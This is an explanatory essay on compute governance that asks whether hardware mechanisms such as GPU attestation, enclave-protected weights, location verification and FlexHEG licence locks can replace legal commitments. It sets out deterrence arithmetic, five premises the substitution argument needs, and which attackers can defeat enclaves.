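# Can hardware-enforced guarantees substitute for legal commitments in AI governance?

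## What hardware guarantees and legal commitments are

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the specialised chips that developers need to train and run it. Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can stop a shipment of them, which they cannot do with an algorithm. They are also expensive, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. So far the rules have mostly been ordinary law. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Such rules depend largely on paperwork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them.

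A hardware-enforced guarantee is a property of a chip or device meant to make a forbidden act impossible, or to prove whether it happened, without relying on the promise of whoever holds the device. For example, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "on-chip governance mechanisms" through which a government could change an export rule with a software update. A legal commitment is a duty under a statute, contract, licence or treaty whose breach carries a remedy or sanction.

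Technical impossibility is the claim that a specific party cannot do a specific act with the access and resources it has. A chip that resists a remote hacker, for example, may not resist a laboratory with physical access to it.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Most of the proposals rely on digital signatures. A device holds a private key, a long secret number, and its maker vouches for a matching public key. The device combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. A related tool, the hash, condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

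Whoever administers an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that prevents the rest of the machine, including the administrator's own software, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, first built one into its graphics processing units (GPUs) with the H100. Much of the design is unpublished, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, reconstructs it by intercepting traffic between the company's software and the chip. The GPU's enclave works with another on the machine's main processor, and sensitive data travels between them in encrypted form. With the protection on, 99.78 per cent of the researchers' attempts to read the H100's control registers from outside returned zero. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has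 not documented what most of them are for.

An enclave offers confidentiality and integrity. It does not offer availability: the operator can always pull the plug.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device that tells a distant party what hardware it has and what software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference model from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides the work among an attester (the device), a verifier (which appraises the device's evidence) and a relying party (which acts on the result). Suppose a hospital rents an H100 chip in somebody else's data centre. Before sending patient records there, it wants to know that the chip is genuine and that its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, is unmodified.

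At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different secret Device Identity Key into each GPU's silicon. The company also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. Each time the GPU starts up, code in its read-only memory runs first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that loads next. The GPU then combines its secret with hashes of that firmware to derive an attestation key, which it will use to sign its report.

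The hospital's verifier first collects the GPU's five certificates, which form a chain from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the machine's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a tampered driver could have supplied a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number, which the GPU must include in the signed report. Without the nonce, an operator could record a good report, change the firmware, and then replay the old report. NVIDIA's documentation page *GPU Claims* lists "nonce match" among the true-or-false fields in the verifier's result.

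The report contains 64 hashes, each of a component or setting, and the version numbers of the driver and firmware. The verifier checks the signature, fetches NVIDIA's list of approved hashes for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state. If they all match, it issues a pass, and the hospital decides whether that is enough to start sending records.

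A pass shows only that the device's hashes match an approved list. Birkholz and colleagues speak of systems verified to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The device can also change a moment after it signs. The hospital must still trust the root of trust, which is the key on which every later signature depends, and the organisation behind it. Here that organisation is NVIDIA, which installs the device keys, signs the certificates, publishes the approved hashes and decides on revocations. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that will also run the verifier, performing the comparison and returning a signed token. The hospital therefore relies on NVIDIA instead of the data-centre operator, and only within NVIDIA's threat model, the designer's statement of which attackers and kinds of access the product is meant to withstand. That model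 excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the circuits inside.

### The mechanisms under discussion

**Location verification** means any method of checking where an exported chip is, from an inspector's visit to the timing of network signals. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours timing, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns, and the server measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after *t* seconds is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make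 it look nearer as long as the signing key stays inside the chip. In April 2026 Ansari rated the software version of this method as near-term. By December it was in use. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that an NVIDIA monitoring system covering more than 100,000 GPUs used communication delay, along with other server data, to assess their locations.

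**Offline licensing** makes a chip stop or slow down unless it holds a current, cryptographically signed licence. The licence is a small file, so in principle someone could carry it to the chip on a memory stick. Ansari describes two versions. In one, from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance. The other, from the researcher James Petrie, is more elaborate and scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence, but no AI chip on the market has a licence lock built for governance.

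**Compute metering** would count the operations a chip performs, so that a developer could show that a training run stayed under a legal threshold. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need about three centuries to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Real runs therefore use thousands of chips, and a useful meter has to add up their counts without missing any or counting work twice. H100s contain performance counters, but a tamper-resistant meter exists only as a design. The counters were built for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined evader.

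**Enclave-protected weights** are model parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model can do) that are decrypted only inside an enclave that has passed attestation. The developer ships the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a server, which releases it to the enclave on the customer's machine if the attestation evidence passes. The customer can then run the model but cannot copy it. Birkholz and colleagues list this as a standard use of attestation, and products already support it. NVIDIA documents software that releases secrets to a workload after it passes attestation. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for such workloads, described GPU enclaves as available on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, with the Rubin generation to follow. Support for large clusters came later than support for single chips. Gu and colleagues' test machine had eight H100s,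 but they could use the protected mode on only one at a time.

**FlexHEG**, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious of these proposals. It adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to an AI chip to check or enforce updatable rules. In Petrie and co-authors' design, as Ansari describes it, this "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data, or certify that a developer did not perform some kind of computation. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody has yet published a figure for how much FlexHEG would slow the chip down. Petrie and co-authors are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions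 to compromise on security and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

### Reporting, proving and preventing

Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Plainer words for what the hardware does are report, prove and prevent.

A reporting mechanism sends information to someone. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is mostly of this type. NVIDIA describes a small program, installed by data-centre staff on their servers, that streams data on temperatures, power use and faults to a dashboard. The program is read-only, so it cannot change how a machine is set up. Anyone reading the dashboard relies on the staff to have installed the program on every server and not altered it.

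A proving mechanism produces evidence that an outsider can check without relying on the operator's honesty. Fleet Intelligence also does some of this. Daily or on demand, it collects signed measurements from each GPU and returns a pass or a fail, though only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so a Hopper chip such as the H100 can appear in the inventory without this proof of integrity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable computing, which needs no enclave and uses cryptography alone to show that a given program produced a given output. Checking the proof usually takes far less computation than running the program again. However, work by Yonadav Shavit, cited by Ansari, suggests that the closely related zero-knowledge proofs have looked too inefficient for full-scale training runs.

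Prevention does not require anyone to read or decide anything at the moment of the forbidden act. For example, a chip slows down when its licence lapses, and model weights stay encrypted if a server does not release the key. Attestation alone prevents nothing, because a GPU that fails the check still computes for any user who never runs the check. It becomes preventive only when someone makes a key, a licence or a network connection depend on the result.

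Whether hardware can replace law depends partly on whether it reports, proves or prevents violations. After a report or proof of a violation, someone with authority still has to respond. Only prevention is meant to remove that need, and the preventive mechanisms built into chips are among the least mature. In Ansari's ratings, the tools that governments could deploy now are mainly monitoring tools, such as billing records and power readings, and institutional ones, such as inspections and export controls. Off-switches built into chips still need research.

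### The parts of a legal commitment

A legal commitment has parties, a duty, an interpreter who settles disputes about what the duty means, and a remedy for breach. These elements vary with the form of the commitment.

| Form | Parties | Example of a duty | Interpreter | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The state and everyone the statute covers | A developer above the EU's compute threshold must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | A regulator, then the courts | Fines, orders to change or stop |
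| Contract | Those who agreed to it | A cloud company must run its supplier's monitoring software | The parties, then a court or arbitrator | Damages, termination |
| Export licence | A government agency, the exporter and, through its conditions, the recipient | The recipient may not send the chips on to another country | The agency, then the courts | Loss of the licence, fines, a ban on future exports, prosecution |
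| Treaty | States | A state must declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors | The states themselves, or a body they have set up | Protest, suspension of the treaty, sanctions |

These forms are often used together. A treaty usually binds companies only after a state has passed a statute to carry it out, and an exporter who has accepted a licence condition will write the same condition into its sales contract. Hardware can be added without replacing any of them. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, treat on-chip mechanisms as a way for regulators to verify that companies are obeying statutes on AI training, so the law still sets the duty and the remedy while the chip supplies evidence. They also ask who the verifiers would be and how anyone could trust them, which are questions about institutions that chip design can't settle.

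Law mostly works by punishing violations afterwards. People can still physically break it, and may do so in an emergency and argue about it later. In the standard economic model of deterrence, a penalty *S* imposed with probability *p* deters someone from seeking a gain *g* only if *p* × *S* is greater than *g*. If a smuggler expects to make $1 million on a shipment of chips and sees a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter him. Hardware that reports or proves raises *p*. If the chance of getting caught rises to one in two, a penalty of just over $2 million is enough. CSET values location verification on roughly these grounds, as a source of leads for investigators and a cost for smugglers. With hardware that prevents violations, the smuggler instead compares *g* with the cost of defeating the chip, and this comparison need not include a penalty.

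Using hardware to prevent an act requires someone to write the rule in advance, in a form a machine can test, without knowing the circumstances. A mistake in the rule then affects everyone who holds the chip, including those who have done nothing wrong. With a badly drafted statute, a prosecutor and a judge at least consider the case before anyone is fined.

### One promise, written twice

The promise "these chips will stay in country X" might be written into an export licence as the condition that *the recipient shall not export or transfer the items outside country X without the prior written authorisation of the licensing agency*. The exporter and the recipient then know what they owe and to whom. If a chip fails and the nearest repair shop is across the border, the recipient can write to the agency for permission to send it there. If the recipient sells the chips abroad without permission,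 the condition can't physically prevent the shipment. The agency has to discover the sale, prove it and reach someone it can punish.

The same promise can be implemented as a check on the chip. Once a day, landmark servers in country X send the chip a random number, which it signs and returns. If the reply arrives quickly enough to place the chip inside the border, a licensing server signs a permit for another 30 days. A chip without a valid permit falls to 1 per cent of its speed. CNAS proposed something close to this as an early step, with firmware that ties a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence. A truck can still carry the chips out of the country, but they are soon worth much less to the buyer. A chip sent abroad for repair also loses its permit, unless someone has programmed an exception into the server. The check does not stop a customer in a third country from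 renting the chips over the internet, because the chips have not moved. Closing that gap required a legal rule on remote access, which the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The arrangement that NVIDIA announced two weeks later borrows from both versions. It requires "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPU capacity, to run Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department can audit the identity and location of their chips. NVIDIA imposes this requirement on its customers commercially, while the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory, is still before Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify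 as official partners, so a provider that refuses risks its standing with NVIDIA. If a provider's chips turn up in the wrong country, it faces an audit, but the chips keep running in the meantime because Fleet Intelligence is read-only.

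## The argument that hardware can replace legal promises

NVIDIA's monitoring programme leaves others to punish a company whose chips turn up in the wrong country. The argument for replacing legal promises with hardware starts from cases where nobody can punish the offender, or where punishment would come too late to matter.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, gives the shortest version of the argument. A government that restricts its own AI companies wants assurance that rivals cannot ignore the same restrictions. Without that assurance, everyone keeps worrying mainly about who will release a more powerful system first. Legal systems usually penalise rule-breakers afterwards, but a large enough catastrophe could make the penalty pointless. The memo proposes a chip that would give all sides high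 confidence that "no player has the technical option" of breaking the rules on its own.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. They name two groups that conventional deterrence fails to stop: terrorist organisations, which may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. A rule built into the chip would bind both because it does not depend on the threat of punishment. It could also require less surveillance. To punish violations, a government has to find out who used which chips for what, whereas a chip that blocks a forbidden computation need not report anything.

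O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that suspicion alone can start a race. If each developer thinks the others are secretly breaking the rules, each has a reason to break them too, even if nobody had planned to. Chips that need a licence to run would give developers some grounds to believe that everyone is following the rules.

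### When prevention works better than liability

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when a society should let victims sue after an accident and when it should set safety rules in advance. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their work. They also cost less to run, since courts act only after someone is harmed. Advance rules have the advantage when a company could never pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

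Suppose an AI company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 million, and it has no financial reason to buy a $2 million precaution that would remove the risk. The FlexHEG memo describes an extreme version of this problem, in which nobody could collect any damages.

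Shavell's alternative to lawsuits, however, was also a form of law. Before anyone is harmed, a regulator can inspect a data centre, refuse a licence for a training run, or fine a developer for skipping a safety test. The memo's point about timing therefore counts against relying on penalties after a disaster, but it does not show that chips must replace legal duties that apply earlier. That conclusion also requires that developers would break those duties and that no inspector would catch them in time. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) comes closer to the hardware case because it includes preventing an act outright among the options. Prevention is attractive when even the heaviest available sanction would not deter, but whoever prevents an act has to know in advance that it is harmful.

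### Promises that a party cannot take back

The argument also concerns trust between rivals. Suppose two AI labs would each stop training larger models for six months if it were sure the other would too. Each can announce a pause, but each knows that the other would gain by quietly resuming. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such situations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), observing that a party can strengthen its position by giving up some of its options, provided the other side can see that it has done so. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight believable, because his soldiers can no longer retreat.

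Petrie and colleagues propose something similar under the name "binding commitments". A chip owner places a set of chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove the rule early, and the chips prove to outsiders that it is in force. Each lab could also promise to renew its commitment well before it runs out, so that a failure to renew would warn the other. Both labs may be reluctant to go first, so the proposed solution is to take turns, with each lab binding only some of its chips in each round. If each round binds a tenth, the lab that moves first risks a tenth of its chips before it sees how the other responds.

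Schelling also thought that courts make promises credible. He noted that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a borrower who could not be forced to repay. Two labs in the same country can already make a contract and sue each other over it. Hardware guarantees are more useful where no court has authority over the parties, as between rival states. But they replace little law there, because the parties had little enforceable law to begin with.

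### Code as a form of regulation

The idea that a technical limit can take the place of a rule comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he described four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture is the way people have built the physical or digital world, and on the internet it is largely software code. A speed limit and a speed bump both slow drivers, but the bump works without a police officer, even on a driver who has never read the traffic laws.

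Lessig thought that replacing law with code could do harm. Copy protection can restrict more than copyright law does, for example by stopping a teacher from showing a film clip that the law allows her to use. People may also fail to recognise a technical limit as a government's decision, which makes it harder for them to object. A chip that blocks a training run could raise both problems, and its owner might have nobody to hear a good legal defence.

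### The argument as five premises

The conclusion that a hardware guarantee can take the place of a legal commitment needs more than a strong lock. No single author sets the whole argument out, but it depends on five premises:

1. The party bound by the rule cannot break the mechanism.
2. Nobody can change the mechanism outside the agreed procedure.
3. The rule that the mechanism enforces is the rule that the parties promised.
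4. Courts accept the resulting impossibility as final.
5. Governments do not override the mechanism, forbid it or punish people for using it.

Suppose a lab promises a rival that for one year it will not train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The two labs then replace their written contract with chips that block training past the limit. The rival loses its protection if the lab's engineers can open the enclosure and disable the operation counter. The FlexHEG memo requires that even highly sophisticated physical tampering must not bypass the check without leaving the device permanently unusable.

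The rival is no better off if the chipmaker can quietly send the lab new firmware with a higher limit. The memo also calls for decision-makers to be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. That requires a way to change them, and who may use it matters a great deal.

The counter can also work perfectly without achieving the promise's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a system of several neural networks that each handle some of the inputs. A chip training one of these networks has no straightforward way to detect that the network is part of a larger system. The lab could stay under the limit on each network and exceed it overall, although Petrie and colleagues expect a system built from smaller parts to perform worse.

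Suppose that novelists win a copyright case against the lab, and the judge orders it to retrain its best model without their books. Retraining would take more than 10²⁶ operations, and the lab replies that its chips cannot do it. The fourth premise holds only if the judge leaves the matter there. If she instead fines the lab daily for having locked itself out, the lab is still subject to the law. A government could go further and order the chipmaker to write an override, or ban chips with such locks from its market. Petrie and colleagues accept that states might see binding international rules on their chips as a violation of their sovereignty. They discuss tampering, updates and the limits of what a chip can check at length, but hardly mention courts.

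The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59 per cent confident that they all hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). When one fails, some legal work usually becomes necessary again. If people can break the lock, for instance, somebody has to investigate and punish tampering. If the rule on the chip differs from the promise, somebody has to decide what the promise meant.

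### Substitute, complement or evidence

People who favour governance hardware make three claims about it, often without separating them. The first is that hardware can substitute for law, so the parties can drop the legal duty. The second is that hardware complements law by making people more likely to obey a duty that stays in force. The third, and most modest, is that hardware supplies evidence that helps somebody else decide whether a breach has occurred.

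Few authors make the substitution claim in full. The original FlexHEG concept of the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, which Petrie and colleagues describe in an appendix, comes closest. Chips would automatically enforce internationally agreed rules, with no software bugs and no possibility of tampering, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The FlexHEG memo likewise predicts that checks on the chip itself would remove the need for central chip registries and even for human inspections. But governments would still have to agree on the rules, so the chips would replace the enforcement of law more than the making of it. The memo also stops short of calling after-the-fact penalties unnecessary, describing them only as possibly inadequate on their own.

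By April 2025 Dalrymple and his co-authors had retreated from this vision. They judged key parts of it technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and because nobody could justify trusting a device so much before it was widely used. They now present inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and financial intelligence as complements to FlexHEG, and say these simpler methods may make it unnecessary if the main states trust one another enough.

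In a January 2024 RAND working paper, Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues call such mechanisms "a complement to, but not a substitute for all, export controls", as quoted by EA Crux Project, an online reference work. The word "all" leaves room for replacing some controls. The paper's subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from export classifications that otherwise cover them. A chip with the right hardware might then escape a licensing requirement, but the exemption would itself be a legal rule that the government could withdraw.

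rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, would tighten its limits on less secure chips. Exporters could still ship additional chips, up to an earlier limit of 1,700, if the bureau and its partner agencies had certified them as highly secure. O’Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp writing in a personal capacity, think that reliable location reports could spare some countries from new export controls. To roll back existing controls, they write, governments might need an extremely high level of confidence, and would probably still want several layers of defence. CNAS gives hardware yet another supporting role. If a chip's user refuses to take part in a verification process that the law requires, the authorities could decline to renew the chip's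 operating licence. The law creates the duty in this case, and the chip carries out the sanction.

The claim that hardware can provide evidence of compliance is common in work on export enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines verification as obtaining information that establishes with high confidence whether someone has violated the controls. Someone still has to act on that information. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a verification mechanism cannot even force anyone to submit to verification. Getting them to submit also depends on the threat of a non-technical response, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales.

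*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that technical controls inside chips cannot stand in for enforcement by institutions. One reason is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and it takes investigators to find out which.

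### A deterrence example

The difference between complementing law and replacing it shows up in simple arithmetic. Law on its own deters when the expected penalty, *pS*, exceeds the gain, *g*. Hardware can add a cost *c*, which the violator has to pay to get round it. The condition then becomes

*c* + *pS* > *g*.

All the figures below are invented. The violator stands to gain 100 and cares only about the average result.

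| Arrangement | Cost of getting round the hardware | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost of violating | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 0 | 0.1 | 300 | 30 | No |
| Law with hardware | 20 | 0.3 | 300 | 110 | Yes |
| Hardware alone | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 | No |

Law alone fails because the violator expects to lose only 30. The hardware raises this expected loss to 110, but only through both of its effects together. Better detection alone would raise it to 90, and the added cost of 20 alone would raise it to 50. With the penalty set to zero, the same hardware fails by a wide margin, because detection has no consequences for the violator and only the added cost of 20 remains.

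The combination also lowers the penalty needed to deter a violation, from more than 1,000 without the hardware to more than about 267 with it. But the violator must be able to pay the penalty. If he owns only 200, the expected cost falls to 80 and he goes ahead. Shavell makes this point about companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

In this example, the hardware works alone only if defeating it costs more than 100. A lock that cost 120 to defeat would deter this violator without any penalty, so the substitution claim is correct here. The same lock would not deter a government that valued the violation at 10,000. The gain from a violation can also grow over time. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. This cost tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated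 the capability, so more actors come to want it. Suppose a capability is worth 150 and costs 50 to acquire, for a net gain of 100. If the acquisition cost drops to 20, the gain rises to 130, and the lock that costs 120 to defeat no longer deters the violator.

### What full substitution would require

In this example, full substitution means that defeating the hardware must cost every party more than that party could gain, for as long as the rule matters. Aarne and Petrie, working from the engineering side, give three similar conditions for FlexHEG to work without a registry of who holds which chips. Every device must be perfectly tamper-proof and must permanently disable itself if anyone interferes with it. The mechanism must always be able to block violations, so that nobody needs to deter them with punishment. And there must be no concern that people will break the rules using chips that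 lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions might eventually be met, but are very unlikely to be met when anyone first relies seriously on the technology.

Hardware protection may have to be perfect, because compromising a single device could be enough to steal a powerful model from a network of protected chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in depth. If a manufacturer had slipped in 1,000 bad chips, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 bad chips and 0.1 per cent for one.

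A separate difficulty is that all five premises could be true of one chip while its owner uses another that is unprotected. This matters a great deal for a rule about what anyone may train, though it may not matter for a narrow promise about specific machines in one building. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have an international body register chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the equipment inside them, and carry out random inspections. They expect that a mature system of built-in rules could leave most AI chips largely untracked. Even so, a country that can make its own chips could start producing them without the mechanism, and no device on existing chips would stop it. Countries would have to keep negotiating over which chips must carry the mechanism, and rely on one another to build them that way.

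## Whether the party holding the machine can break the guarantee

The first of the five premises is that the party bound by the rule cannot break the mechanism. Whether this is true depends on who that party is. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) sort attackers of AI devices by their access. Some can only send inputs and read outputs, some control the operating system, some physically hold the device, and some can open the chip in a laboratory. They argue that a meaningful security claim states the attacker's budget, including time, equipment and the number of captured devices.

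Enclave-protected weights are a good test of the premise because companies already sell the technology, and the developer often wants to restrain the company that holds the machine.

### What the enclave should stop

Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a cloud company abroad, the host. The contract lets the host run the model for paying customers but forbids it to copy the model or remove its safeguards. If the host broke the contract, the developer would have to discover the breach and sue in the host's country, and by then copies of the model might be anywhere.

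Ordinary encryption on disk and on the network protects a model's weights only until someone uses the model, because a chip needs the decrypted weights to compute with them. The enclave protects the weights during use. The developer's server sends the decryption key only after attestation, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave on the host's processor and GPUs. Customers' prompts and the model's answers also travel to and from the enclave encrypted.

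If everything works, the host supplies the building and the electricity and never sees the weights.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares this to digital rights management, the technology that lets people watch a film without being able to copy it. It also notes that a 2024 RAND playbook recommended enclaves among 167 measures for protecting weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain the commercial appeal in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from RAND and the security company Irregular. A developer can run a closed model on a customer's own servers, or on a telecoms company's equipment, and still keep control of the weights. The harm from theft would go beyond lost sales, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards with a little further training and pass the result on.

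Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98 per cent of unprotected performance, and the company's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one protected domain. VentureBeat concluded that security managers could now verify their cloud systems cryptographically instead of relying on "contractual trust with cloud providers", which is a commercial version of the claim that hardware can substitute for legal commitments.

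### Four parties who might want the weights

**A remote intruder** who takes over the host's operating system could read the weights straight out of memory on an ordinary server. The enclave keeps the weights encrypted, so this theft fails unless the intruder finds a flaw in the protected software, a risk that NVIDIA lists as outside the protection. Gu and colleagues found that the system encrypts the messages between the driver and the GPU but leaves some information about how those messages are queued unencrypted. They still called the technology a major step forward. "Cannot copy the weights" is a reasonable summary of the guarantee against a remote intruder.

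**A cloud administrator** works for the host and controls all of its software, but does not enter the server hall. Enclave designers had this person in mind. According to NVIDIA, an administrator who inspects memory, searches the disks or runs debugging tools will not see the enclave's contents. There is some reason for caution, since Ansari lists a series of attacks on SGX, an earlier Intel enclave, and Oesch and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes induce hardware faults using software alone. The administrator can also still shut the model down, so an enclave cannot enforce a promise to keep it available.

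The data-centre owner has physical access to the servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that the current Intel and AMD enclaves are designed on the assumption that an attacker may control every layer of the host's software but can never physically reach the server. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat attestation at low cost, and SecurityWeek reported that this extended to NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the Intel and AMD enclaves.

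In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responded to research on a physical attack by saying that it planned no mitigations because such attacks were out of scope. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement to the same effect. AMD gave other researchers a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. A vendor may still address an attack it has excluded. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD released fixes as an extra precaution for a flaw that also required physical access. But customers have no grounds to expect such fixes, because the vendor never promised them.

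The exclusion makes sense for the products' original market. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries about hackers, other tenants and the occasional dishonest administrator, and the cloud company has its own reasons to guard the building. The developer in the example, by contrast, has a host that keeps the machine in its own hall, has as much time as it likes and has a motive to copy the model. If the host can fake the attestation evidence, the developer's server will send the key to a machine that protects nothing. The developer also can't tell from the evidence which building the machine is in. *Proof of Cloud* explains that attestation certifies the processor model, its internal code and the software it started with, but not its location.

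A state can do everything the owner can, and it has better laboratories. Ansari expects a capable state to be able to probe and even edit the circuits of an individual chip, though doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging is a more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run. A state can also send police to the data centre and order the owner to open the cabinet. Gekker and colleagues note that even the most advanced enclave systems depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. They do not think enclaves can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable adversaries.

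### Guards, registries and custody contracts

When the party to be bound also holds the machine, someone has to keep that party away from the hardware. Engineers who have tried to solve this problem have mostly relied on people and organisations. *Mind the Gap*, by the blockchain research group Flashbots, proposes a protocol with two roots of trust, in which the chipmaker vouches for the chip and the data-centre operator vouches that the chip is in its building. Intel has announced a comparable endorsement of who owns a machine. According to Flashbots, Google already runs a public registry where a customer can look up a machine's identification number and check that the machine belongs to Google.

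*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a researcher in the same field, recounts the argument, made in a 2024 talk, that the physical security of enclaves is brittle and that it matters where people run them. In zkVerify (2025), a blockchain company describes an alliance it belongs to, whose members audit one another's machines and visit the facilities. Several members must sign each entry in a shared registry, so no member can approve its own machines alone.

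An operator's endorsement helps a customer who trusts Google more than an unknown company with a server in a garage, but it does not protect against the operator itself. If the host in the example digitally signs a statement that the machine is in its guarded hall, the developer still has only the host's word for it.

The developer would therefore want the contract to cover custody of the machine. The contract might give a neutral firm the only keys to a locked cage and let the developer inspect the cage without notice. It might also require the host to report every opening of the cabinet and pay a fixed sum for each one it failed to report. These are ordinary legal commitments, and enforcing them requires somebody to prove a breach and collect the money.

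The hardware still improves the developer's position. An enclave replaces a promise not to copy a file, which the host could break without leaving a trace, with a promise not to open a cabinet, which an inspector can check with a seal and a camera. That makes the contract easier to enforce, but it still depends on what VentureBeat calls "contractual trust," because the developer must trust the host to keep the machine physically secure. Gomes (2026) argues more generally in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that hardware can address risks in how a model runs but does not itself create institutional accountability.

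### Building a box the owner cannot open

Hardware designers can respond by building a stronger enclosure. The FlexHEG enclosure, for example, would erase its secrets if someone broke in. Ansari sees an advantage in a single enclosure over the thousands of small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design, because designers can concentrate their defences on one boundary. The small blocks also have to resist side-channel attacks, in which someone infers a secret from a chip's power use or timing, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for the necessary protection. As a rough guide to the overhead, Oesch and colleagues cite designs that disguise a neural network's calculations, where the protection multiplied the product of chip area and delay by about five. That figure does not apply directly to licence-checking circuits, which do a different job.

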